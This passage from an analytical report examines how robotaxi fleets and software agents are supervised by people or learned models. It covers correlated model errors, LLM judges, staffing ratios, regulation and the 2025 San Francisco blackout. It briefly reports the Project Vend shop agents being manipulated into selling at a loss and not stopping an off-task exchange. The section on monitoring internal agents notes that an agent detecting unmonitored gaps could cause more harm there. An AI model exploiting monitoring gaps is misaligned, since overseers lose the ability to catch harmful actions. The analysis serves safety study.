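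Interrupting software agents can do similar harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies critic models that watch an agent work and step in when they predict that it will fail. Some interventions prevented a failure, but others caused one in a task that was going well. Even perfect prediction would have raised the success rate by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. Using a critic with 14 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion did not improve the predictions. Where interruptions did more harm than good, letting agents finish and then selecting among their results worked better, but a robotaxi operator can't run several versions of a trip and choose the best one.

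### Calibrating a request for help

A robot can ask for help when it is unsure, as robotaxis do, instead of relying on a separate monitor. The designer then has to decide how unsure the robot must be before it asks. A language model's own confidence is a poor guide, because the model can be very confident in a wrong answer. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks a model's confidence against cases with known answers.

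In their example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. With a success target of 90%, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers collect example scenarios (400 in these experiments) and label the correct action in each.
2. In each scenario, a language model lists possible actions and assigns a confidence to each.
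3. Software finds the confidence level that the correct action reached in 90% of the scenarios. Suppose that this level is 0.2.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. If only one remains, it goes ahead. If the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain, so it asks a person to choose.

The correct action is then among the remaining options at least 90% of the time, however unreliable the model's confidence is, but a worse model leads to more requests for help. In tests on simulated and real robots, the method needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives.

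The guarantee assumes that the supervisor's answers are always right. Ren and colleagues used people as supervisors but note that another kind of supervisor could be used. If robots asked a learned model for help in 30% of scenarios and it was wrong 5% of the time, the highest possible failure rate would rise from 10% to 11.5%.

The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios come from the same mix as the calibration scenarios. Suppose a blackout makes 30% of a fleet's scenarios unlike anything in the calibration data. The guarantee still covers the other 70%, so the overall guaranteed rate falls from 90% to 63%. In the worst case, the robots are confidently wrong in every unfamiliar scenario and never ask for help in them.

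*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also mentions smaller changes, such as worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operators' behaviour, as reasons why such guarantees do not strictly hold in deployment. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), how much a guarantee weakens depends on how much the pattern of the policy's errors changes, whatever the cause. A fleet could therefore move to a new city without weakening the guarantee much if its errors there were similar to its earlier ones.

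The loss can be large in practice. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the threshold of one learned monitor so that it would raise false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. On new tasks, the false alarm rate was 26.5%.

Some guarantees are also narrower than they sound. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) guarantees a limit on false alarms during successful attempts. The calibration needs no examples of failure, so the guarantee can't limit missed failures, which matter more for safety than false alarms.

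For fleets, the biggest gap is that these guarantees are averages. Calibration can limit each machine's chance of failing (p in the earlier formula for the spread of failures in a fleet), but it does not limit the correlation between failures (r).

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured correlation between errors much more thoroughly for language models than for robots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

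Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Comparing their answers would reveal almost none of those errors.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that does take this into account:

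error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the expected overlap is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the observed overlap is 92%, error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals r. In this example, when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

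Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

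Kim and colleagues found the same bias and explained how it arises. A judge marks a model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A learned supervisor would probably be worst at catching errors it would have made itself, although neither study tested supervisors of physical machines.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to come mainly from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

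Most of these models are now old, but work from 2026 reports similar patterns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges on a benchmark and found that errors by models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. This was about the same as the correlation between Google's Gemini models (0.40), so using several companies' models added little independence. The average correlation among six leading judges was 0.44, so together they provide only about as much evidence as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9 independent judges.

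Pairing a leading model with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a correlation of 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate on this benchmark. An operator may therefore have to choose between an accurate backup and an independent one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same questions. For both reasons, the 0.77 figure is weaker evidence that the models share a defect than it first appears.

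There is also some evidence that models can make fairly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to check the work of software agents. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

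Even this overlap may be higher than it would be if the checkers' errors were independent. If overlap means the share of errors made by either checker that both made, two independent checkers that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%. But the result suggests that checkers of agents' work share fewer errors than models answering multiple-choice questions, and checking work is closer to what a supervisor does.

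### Using a different model as a checker

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did worse than the best model because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

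A second model can be more useful for flagging possible errors, where the system sets an item aside if the two models disagree. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested this on models that had to click on the right point in an image. Asking GPT-6.1 a second time caught only 4 of its 23 errors, because it usually repeated them, while asking a different model caught 14.

The different model also disagreed more often when GPT-6.1 was right, so the system set more items aside. When both methods accepted 93% of items, the different model caught 9 errors and GPT-6.1 caught 6 of its own. Much of the original gain therefore came from setting more items aside. With only 23 errors, the difference between 9 and 6 could be due to chance.

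The alarm reduced the number of wrong answers that got through, but the models shared some of the remaining errors. For 39% of GPT-6.1's errors, both models chose the same wrong point. In a fleet, every item set aside would mean a stopped vehicle or more work for a person.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a smaller difference. Two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. These figures measure overlap in what the reviewers found rather than in what they missed, so they are only indirect evidence about shared errors. But they suggest that using a different model for the second review makes the findings only somewhat more varied.

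### Agent teams with and without a coordinator

An orchestrator is a software agent that assigns work to other agents and checks the results, which makes it the closest software equivalent of a fleet supervisor. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study led by Google researchers, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving every design the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning. In independent teams, agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided the work and cross-checked the results.

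By one measure, independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These numbers are easy to misread. They estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, based on the text that the agents produced, and do not mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks. The average success rates differed much less:

| Design | Tasks completed | Failure rate relative to one agent |
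|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Team of equals that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 |

The orchestrator therefore made total error lower than in an unchecked team, but not lower than for an unsupervised single agent. Checking was particularly good at catching omissions. Agents lost track of facts they had established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Coordination introduced its own errors, such as misunderstood messages, at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams.

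Results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, an orchestrator could ask one agent to study the news, another to read company filings and a third to assess operations. The average success rate rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. In a crafting game where each step depended on the previous one, the rate fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. The orchestrator split a simple sequence into unnecessary jobs, such as looking up a recipe that was available instantly.

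Mixing models did not solve these problems. In a small test of 13 mixed teams, the centralised ones completed 12.6 percentage points fewer tasks than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams without an orchestrator did 2 points better, mostly because of the stronger model in them. In a related comparison within each company's models, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator.

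These results apply only partly to vehicle fleets. The largest teams had nine agents, and each team worked on a single task, while most robotaxis make separate trips. The comparisons also don't show whether agents in the same team made the same mistakes. The results are better evidence about software agents, where an orchestrator that checks work seems useful when the work divides naturally and wasteful otherwise.

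### One model managing another

A longer trial had one model approve another's decisions in a real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, first had a single Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into selling items at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which another AI agent, called Seymour Cash, managed the shop's agent. Seymour Cash set sales targets and decided whether to grant requests to give customers lenient financial treatment.

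After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The manager refused more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the full price rather than part of it, as a discount does.

The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suggests this may have happened despite the manager. The company had also introduced newer models, better tools for tracking costs, and instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. With so many changes at once, we can't tell whether the manager reduced total error. Staff were also trying to trick the agents, so ordinary customers might have exposed fewer mistakes.

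The evidence that the two agents shared errors is clearer. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic reports that they had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent flagged a problem, and the manager drafted the terms. Another member of staff then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The manager also sometimes spent all night exchanging messages with the other agent about "eternal transcendence", when it should have stopped the exchange.

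Other changes seem to have worked better than the manager. The instructions to check prices and delivery times made offers more realistic, though customers paid more and waited longer. A third agent that handled only custom merchandise, such as T-shirts, was also more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear separation between its job and the main shop agent's. Both changes narrowed what an agent had to decide, whereas the manager added a second opinion from the same model.

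Andon Labs has since given lead agents more responsibility. Fortune (2026) describes businesses where a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. At one of them, a café, the lead agent advertised a barista job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. At a shop in San Francisco, an agent hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, which limits how much money the workers could lose if the agent makes a mistake.

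## Operating records, official inquiries and staffing rules

In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and can count a supervisor's mistakes. Companies that run real fleets publish much less, mainly how many vehicles and on-duty staff they have, how fast their connections are and how often their cars crash. In every robotaxi fleet described below, people answer the vehicles' remote requests, so these records are evidence about human supervision. They still matter for learned supervisors because they show what a model would have to replace and how much outsiders could find out if the model did badly.

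### What 43 to 1 counts

In February 2026, Waymo had 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This ratio measures how many people are available to help the fleet, not how many cars each agent watches.

Waymo's weekly totals are more informative than the ratio. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work about 705,600 minutes a week, and in that week the cars gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles. Even with no idle time, agents could spend at most 106 seconds per ride, or about 11 seconds per mile. The true figure must be lower, since the 70 include the team that deals with collisions, the police and towing.

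Human Progress, a website that collects good news about technology and living standards, argues that the ratio refutes the claim that these vehicles are remote-controlled cars. The arithmetic supports that, but it doesn't show how much those seconds matter, because an agent can misread a traffic signal in very little time.

The same operation could also truthfully report a ratio of 43, 23 or 10 to 1, depending on what it counts. Dividing all 3,000 cars by the 70 occupied seats gives 43 to 1, but some of those cars are charging or being cleaned at any moment. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles in an average hour, so if the cars average 15 miles per hour, roughly 1,600 are on the road and the ratio is about 23 to 1. Filling 70 seats all week takes at least 290 people working 40 hours each, so counting employees instead of occupied seats gives about one employee for every 10 vehicles.

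The ratio is now out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026. With 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, and keeping the February ratio would take 93 to 105 agents. Waymo told Senator Markey that better driving software has lowered the number of requests per mile, so requests do not grow in step with miles, and that staffing would change accordingly. This is a good reason to expect fewer agents per vehicle on ordinary days, but a much weaker reason to expect that fewer are enough in a blackout, which the recent software improvements may not cover.

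### Chinese fleets and the three-vehicle rule

Pony.ai has moved from 20 vehicles per remote safety worker to 30, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* ("Is Tesla the saviour of robotaxis?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article lists this change and cheaper self-driving hardware among the main reasons that Pony.ai's vehicles now break even individually in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The change cuts the staff needed for each vehicle by a third, so companies have a strong commercial reason to raise the ratio, whether or not they have tested the higher one under difficult conditions.

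Global Times reported that guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport in late 2023 allowed fully autonomous taxis to use remote safety staff if local authorities agreed, with at least one person for every three vehicles. Human Progress attributes the limit to concern about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, and reports that the requirement has since loosened. Pony.ai's reported ratio of vehicles to remote staff is ten times the old limit, which is consistent with a looser rule.

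Besides setting staffing rules, the guidelines require operators who change a vehicle's autonomous functions or upgrade its software to follow the industry ministry's provisions, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This requirement addresses the danger of faulty updates, which staffing ratios cannot remove.

| Operator, rule or estimate | Vehicles per person | Who or what the figure covers |
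|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet, agents on duty |
| Pony.ai, as reported in September 2026 | 30, up from 20 | Remote safety workers |
| Chinese guidelines of 2023 | 3 at most | Remote safety staff for driverless taxis |
| Goldman Sachs estimate, 2026 | 6 | Remote operations staff |
| Goldman Sachs forecast for 2035 | 26 | Remote operations staff |

KrASIA reports the two Goldman Sachs figures. The forecast for 2035 is lower than the ratio Waymo already had, which is odd if both measure the same thing. A likely explanation is that Goldman counts more kinds of staff, or everyone employed rather than everyone on duty, and includes companies with small fleets in its average. Without a common definition, the table can't show which fleet has the fewest supervisors per vehicle.

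Remote workers at the two companies also do different jobs. Pony.ai's workers remind riders to fasten seat belts, trace lost earphones and calm frightened passengers, so 30 vehicles may keep one of them busier than 43 would keep a Waymo agent who only answers driving questions. A learned model that took over the driving questions would still leave most of this other work for people to do.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

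Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies 14 questions each. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, states that none of them disclosed how often remote workers intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility replied that companies have no standard way to count interventions, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

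The senator also asked for every crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. No company described one. Motional answered that it had had none, Waymo and May Mobility claimed confidentiality, and Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with the federal regulator. Waymo also treated its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential, although it disclosed the 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles in the same letter, which gives about 43 vehicles per agent. It presumably plans with more detailed ratios, since it reported tracking requests by city and time of day to make sure enough people are on duty.

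The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | Not listed |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 in the United States, 250 abroad | Not listed |
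| Zoox | Not listed | 333 |

Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The comparison with remote driving is weak because the agent's thinking time adds far more delay than the network does. A car moving at 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the agent then takes 5 seconds to study the scene and reply, the car covers another 67 metres, or the traffic around a stopped car has 5 seconds to change. A learned supervisor could shorten that time considerably, which is an advantage if its answer is right.

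Tesla's missing figures matter more than the others because delay is a much greater problem for the direct remote control that Tesla allows as a last resort.

Every company assured the inquiry that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office contrasts these assurances with a federal finding that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The incident shows that the assurance is too broad, though one case can't show how often the safeguard fails. As with the cones at the roadworks, a car has little to check a remote worker's answer against.

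Markey's office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate and reserves the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. Waymo has not published error rates for either group, which would do much to settle the dispute.

The letters show that shift lengths and breaks differ between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than 8 hours and must take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. An agent in the eleventh hour of a shift counts the same in a ratio as one who has just started, although research on vigilance suggests that they are not equally vigilant.

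### What to measure instead

Markey's office considers the frequency of intervention critical to judging how autonomous the cars are, but Rudin and colleagues, in their 2025 review for MITRE, recommend against using it as a performance measure. In their example, a car is stuck behind a vehicle that blocks a two-lane road. One company's cars ask permission before crossing the double yellow line, while another company has tested the manoeuvre extensively and lets its cars proceed. Both fleets could have the same safe outcomes with very different numbers of requests, and the system that makes more requests might be the safer one.

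The count is a poor score for comparing companies, but together with handling times it determines the load on a team, so it is essential for judging whether the team is large enough. A regulator could ask companies for that load and its daily peak without ranking them by it.

The review sorts remote interactions into three types:

- **Approval:** the vehicle proposes one or more options, and the person confirms or chooses.
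- **Input:** the person supplies the answer, for example by drawing a path or identifying an object.
- **Request:** the person acts without a prompt from the vehicle, for example by telling it to stop or by closing an area to the fleet.

These types suggest different risks for a learned supervisor, although the review is about people. A wrong approval requires both a bad proposal from the vehicle and a supervisor's mistake in accepting it, but the two mistakes may well coincide if the vehicle and supervisor run on similar models. When the supervisor gives input, its error alone can start a problem, and only the vehicle's checks can then stop it. To make a request, the supervisor must also notice the problem, and closing the wrong area could misdirect hundreds of vehicles.

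Rudin and colleagues want operators to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until they have enough evidence that it isn't. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, which mostly assume the opposite in their letters.

The review describes two methods for setting staffing levels. The bottom-up method measures each worker's mental, visual and other workload and lowers the ratio of machines to workers if overload is too frequent, as in the trials with a hundred-robot swarm. The top-down method tests the outcomes of the whole operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the top-down method for commercial drones and sets no maximum number of aircraft per pilot. The company chooses a ratio, tests it across 13 categories, including weather, flight distance and route complexity, and may operate at that ratio if no failures occur.

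This is a better approach than picking a number, since it tests the drones, software and people together. It also applies to a learned supervisor with little change. How much a test without failures proves depends on its length and contents. After 300 hours without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure in 100 hours, at 95% confidence. And if the drones in the test never get into trouble at the same time, the result is weak evidence of how well the system would cope when they do.

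Rudin and colleagues also suggest raising the ratio step by step until failures appear, then operating near that point. This finds the limit for ordinary requests efficiently, but it seems a poor way to prepare for emergencies, because a team working near its limit on a normal day has almost no spare capacity when demand doubles.

The review cites a study of staffing between four and eight patients per nurse, in which deaths were highest and costs lowest at eight. In an intensive care unit, survival fell sharply once nurses' workload passed a threshold on a standard scale. Rudin and colleagues infer that workload can serve as an early indicator of outcomes. This seems reasonable for human agents, but a learned supervisor's answers could get steadily worse without any sign of overload.

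Their proposed set of ten measures avoids counting requests:

1. How long vehicles stay stopped in the road without a planned reason.
2. How often a crew must go out to recover a vehicle.
3. How often emergency workers must change what they are doing because of a vehicle.
4. Collisions that happen just after remote assistance.
5. How often staff order a vehicle to stop safely.
6. How long it takes to close an area to the fleet.
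7. How often vehicles enter a closed area.
8. Repeat incidents from a problem the company already knew about.
9. Time during which the operations centre does not function.
10. Time during which the fleet does not run.

The fourth measure comes closest to isolating the supervisor's own mistakes. The first is the most useful for detecting overload, and the review sensibly recommends publishing the whole distribution of stopping times instead of only counting stops over two minutes.

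Even so, the list omits the largest number of vehicles stopped at the same moment. The review recommends that companies divide the listed figures by miles, fleet size or staff. Suppose one fleet has a single 20-minute stoppage every day for a year, and another has 365 such stoppages on one evening and none on any other day. Their yearly rates and distributions are identical, but the largest number of vehicles stopped at the same moment would distinguish them. It would also be the most direct evidence of whether a shared supervisor makes failures coincide.

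All these measures depend on honest records. The review recommends a "just culture", in which staff can report errors without punishment. Waymo decertifies agents immediately after mistakes and retrains them before they return. This protects passengers, but it could make agents less willing to report errors that the company's audits missed.

### What the crash record can show

Waymo told the senator in February that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports a newer comparison by the company, covering more than 270 million miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The second figure also counts less severe injuries, so the lower percentage does not mean that the cars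 became more dangerous.

This is strong evidence that the whole system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the driving software, the sensors, the choice of streets, the maintenance and the remote agents. Nobody has run the same cars on the same streets with a different supervisor, so the agents could be preventing many crashes, preventing none, or causing a few that the software's good record outweighs.

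A single bad day also barely changes an average over so many miles. At four million miles a week, one day's driving is about 0.2% of the total. If the crash rate that day were ten times the usual rate, the 82% reduction would fall by only about 0.3 percentage points. The figure also wouldn't include cars that stop in the road and block a fire engine without hitting anything.

A company could learn much more from an experiment in which a learned model drafted the answers to a random half of routine requests and people answered the rest unaided. It could then compare wrong answers between the two groups, along with long stops and hard braking in the minutes that followed. Crashes would be too rare to compare this way. The experiment would also measure only average risk, because a day when the whole fleet is in trouble would supply just one observation, however many cars it involved.

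### Software agents

Software agents propose actions much more often than cars request help. If 50 coding agents each propose an action every 30 seconds, they produce 100 a minute. A person who needs 6 seconds to judge each one can review 10 a minute, so reviewing them all would take ten people working without pause. If a learned classifier approves 99% of the actions, a person has to review only one a minute. That is manageable, but no person checks the other 99, so safety depends on how many harmful actions the classifier approves.

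One person can direct a large team when something reliable checks the result. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a project in which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The checker is ordinary software that rejects any invalid step, so the researcher did not have to read the proof for logical errors. Few other tasks have such a reliable check. For example, an agent might delete the wrong customer records without breaking any rule that a program can test. The project is therefore good evidence about coordination, but it provides little evidence about whether a person or a model could catch harmful actions by the same number of agents.

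A monitor must also cover what the agents do. In October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents had gaps in its coverage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes wider coverage, which now includes every evaluation and every reinforcement learning (trial and error) training run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

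The effect of a gap is easy to calculate. If c is the share of activity that the monitor covers and m is the share of harmful actions it misses within that activity, then:

total share missed = (1 − c) + c × m

If a monitor covers 90% of actions and misses 5% of the harmful ones it checks, 14.5% of harmful actions go undetected, about two-thirds of them because they were never monitored. Halving the miss rate would lower the total only to 12.3%, whereas monitoring every action would lower it to 5%. This calculation assumes that harmful actions are equally likely whether or not they are monitored. If an agent could detect where it was unmonitored and caused more harm there, gaps in coverage would account for a larger share of the undetected actions.

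Robotaxis have a similar gap when a car's software makes a mistake with high confidence and sends no request for help. Zoox wrote to the senator that its staff monitor the fleet as well as answer requests. That could close part of the gap, though one person can't watch many cars closely.

### What the rules require

California has the most detailed public rules for robotaxi supervision, and they set response times instead of a ratio. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on April 28, 2026, with some provisions taking effect at once and others over the following months. Their main requirements for supervision are:

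- Companies must respond to calls from police, fire and medical crews within 30 seconds.
- When emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet standards for licences and training.
- Companies must report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles.

The department can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. It could therefore control staffing indirectly, by capping the fleet of a company whose team can't keep up.

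The 30-second rule protects emergency crews without requiring a large team. In the earlier example with 800 vehicles in trouble, 70 agents each need about a minute per answer, so one becomes free roughly every second. If calls from emergency crews go to the front of the queue, the company can answer them almost immediately while about 630 vehicles are still waiting. However, only some agents may be qualified to take these calls. At Waymo, a specialised team in the United States deals with the police. If such a team had 10 people, all on calls lasting 10 minutes, the next caller would wait about a minute on average. The rule therefore tests whether a company has enough specialist staff, but a company could pass it while most of its stranded cars got no help.

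A prompt response also does not guarantee a solution. A model could answer every call within a second, meeting a simple response-time limit, and still misidentify the car blocking a fire engine.

The two-minute rule creates a task for which a learned model might be both useful and dangerous. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, officials may describe the closed area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable method. Someone must then mark that area on the map and send it to every car. A model could do this faster than a person, but if it confused two streets with similar names, the whole fleet would avoid the wrong place. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, so cars that need help at a dark junction may take much longer to leave.

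The order defines a remote assistant as a "natural person", so its licence and training standards would not apply to a model that answered the same questions. The model might instead count as part of the automated driving system, and the company would then have to cover it in its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. The safety case must include evidence on the safety of the system's artificial intelligence. But the order describes that system as hardware and software fitted to a vehicle, and a model that serves 3,000 vehicles from a data centre matches that description poorly.

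The safety case must also state what triggers remote assistance, how long responses take, and the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant. Several companies withheld these figures from Senator Markey, so California's regulator should learn more than he did, although the information may not be made public.

Industry guidance also focuses on people. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants. A company could test a model with parts of such an assessment, for example by giving it recorded scenes with known answers. A person who passes will probably handle slightly different scenes sensibly. The drop in performance of specialised failure detectors on new data suggests that this is less safe to assume of a model.

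### Is a fixed ratio a good safety rule?

A fixed ratio is easy to understand and check, and it stops a company from cutting staff to almost nothing, but it ignores how often the vehicles need help. The table shows how many agents would be busy in different conditions if every request from the earlier fleet of 3,000 vehicles were answered immediately and each answer took one minute.

| Condition | Agents needed | On duty at 43 to 1 | On duty at 20 to 1 | On duty at 3 to 1 |
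|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request every 120 minutes | 25 | 70 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Request every 20 minutes | 143 | 70 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 800 vehicles in trouble, request every 5 minutes | 151 | 70 | 150 | 1,000 |
| All 3,000 in trouble, request every 5 minutes | 500 | 70 | 150 | 1,000 |

One person can supervise 43 cars if they rarely request help, but not if each requests it every 20 minutes. At a ratio of 3 to 1, the team could handle every condition in the table, but on a normal day each person would get only one request every 40 minutes. Long quiet periods are bad for attention, and the wages might make the service too expensive to run. Even that team could be slow if all the cars stopped at once and each needed 3 minutes of help, because the last cars would wait 6 minutes for help.

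A fixed ratio also requires the same number of workers per vehicle even if a company makes its vehicles more independent. It leaves room for disagreement over which vehicles and workers count, as the three possible ratios for Waymo show.

Response times are closer to what matters, but a regulator has to set the limit carefully. If 95% of requests in a month must get an answer within 30 seconds, a company could miss the target for every request on one day and still comply, because one day is about 3% of the month. The limit would have to apply to the worst hour. The regulator would also have to measure wrong answers, or companies could meet the limit by answering carelessly or by making their cars ask less often.

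Zoox told the senator that it tracks how busy its staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Unlike a fixed ratio, this ties the size of the fleet to the actual workload. It works best when demand rises gradually, because in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the road and taking them out of service may require help from the same staff.

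The case for a minimum number of people is strongest when a learned model answers most requests. Suppose the model answers 99% of requests from the fleet of 3,000. If it went down, an operator that kept only 10 people would face a queue of about 1,800 vehicles, as calculated earlier. An operator with 70 people would have almost no queue on an ordinary day. But while the model worked, each of the 70 would get a real request only once every 4 hours and 40 minutes. They would need regular practice on recorded scenes to stay competent, and the operator would be paying mainly for a reserve.

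A regulator could set the size of that reserve through a drill. The operator would switch off the learned supervisor, present the staff with a realistic surge of simulated requests, and show that they could answer the urgent ones in time while the remaining vehicles reached safe places to stop. The FAA already lets a drone company qualify for its ratio through tests. If those tests also included the loss of the model and simultaneous problems across the fleet, they would cover the conditions in which a ratio based on ordinary days is most likely to fail.

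## Case reports: fleets that stopped all at once

In San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis sent more requests for help during a blackout than the company's staff could answer in time. In Wuhan in March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in traffic, apparently because a shared system had failed. Waymo used people to answer its cars' requests, and Baidu has not explained which system failed or whether any part of it was a learned model. Any account of how a learned supervisor would have changed either event is therefore an inference.

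### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of the city that Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes the driving software also sends a request for a remote agent to confirm that the car may enter the junction, and the car waits until the agent answers.

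Some of the times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and one by the city, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Others come from *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story based on the mayor's text messages and reprinted by Mass Transit.

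| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars meet the first dark signals and have little trouble with them. |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters have to move it. |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells the Chronicle that its cars are still serving the city. |
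| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal. Answers slow down, and some cars stand waiting at junctions. |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes. |
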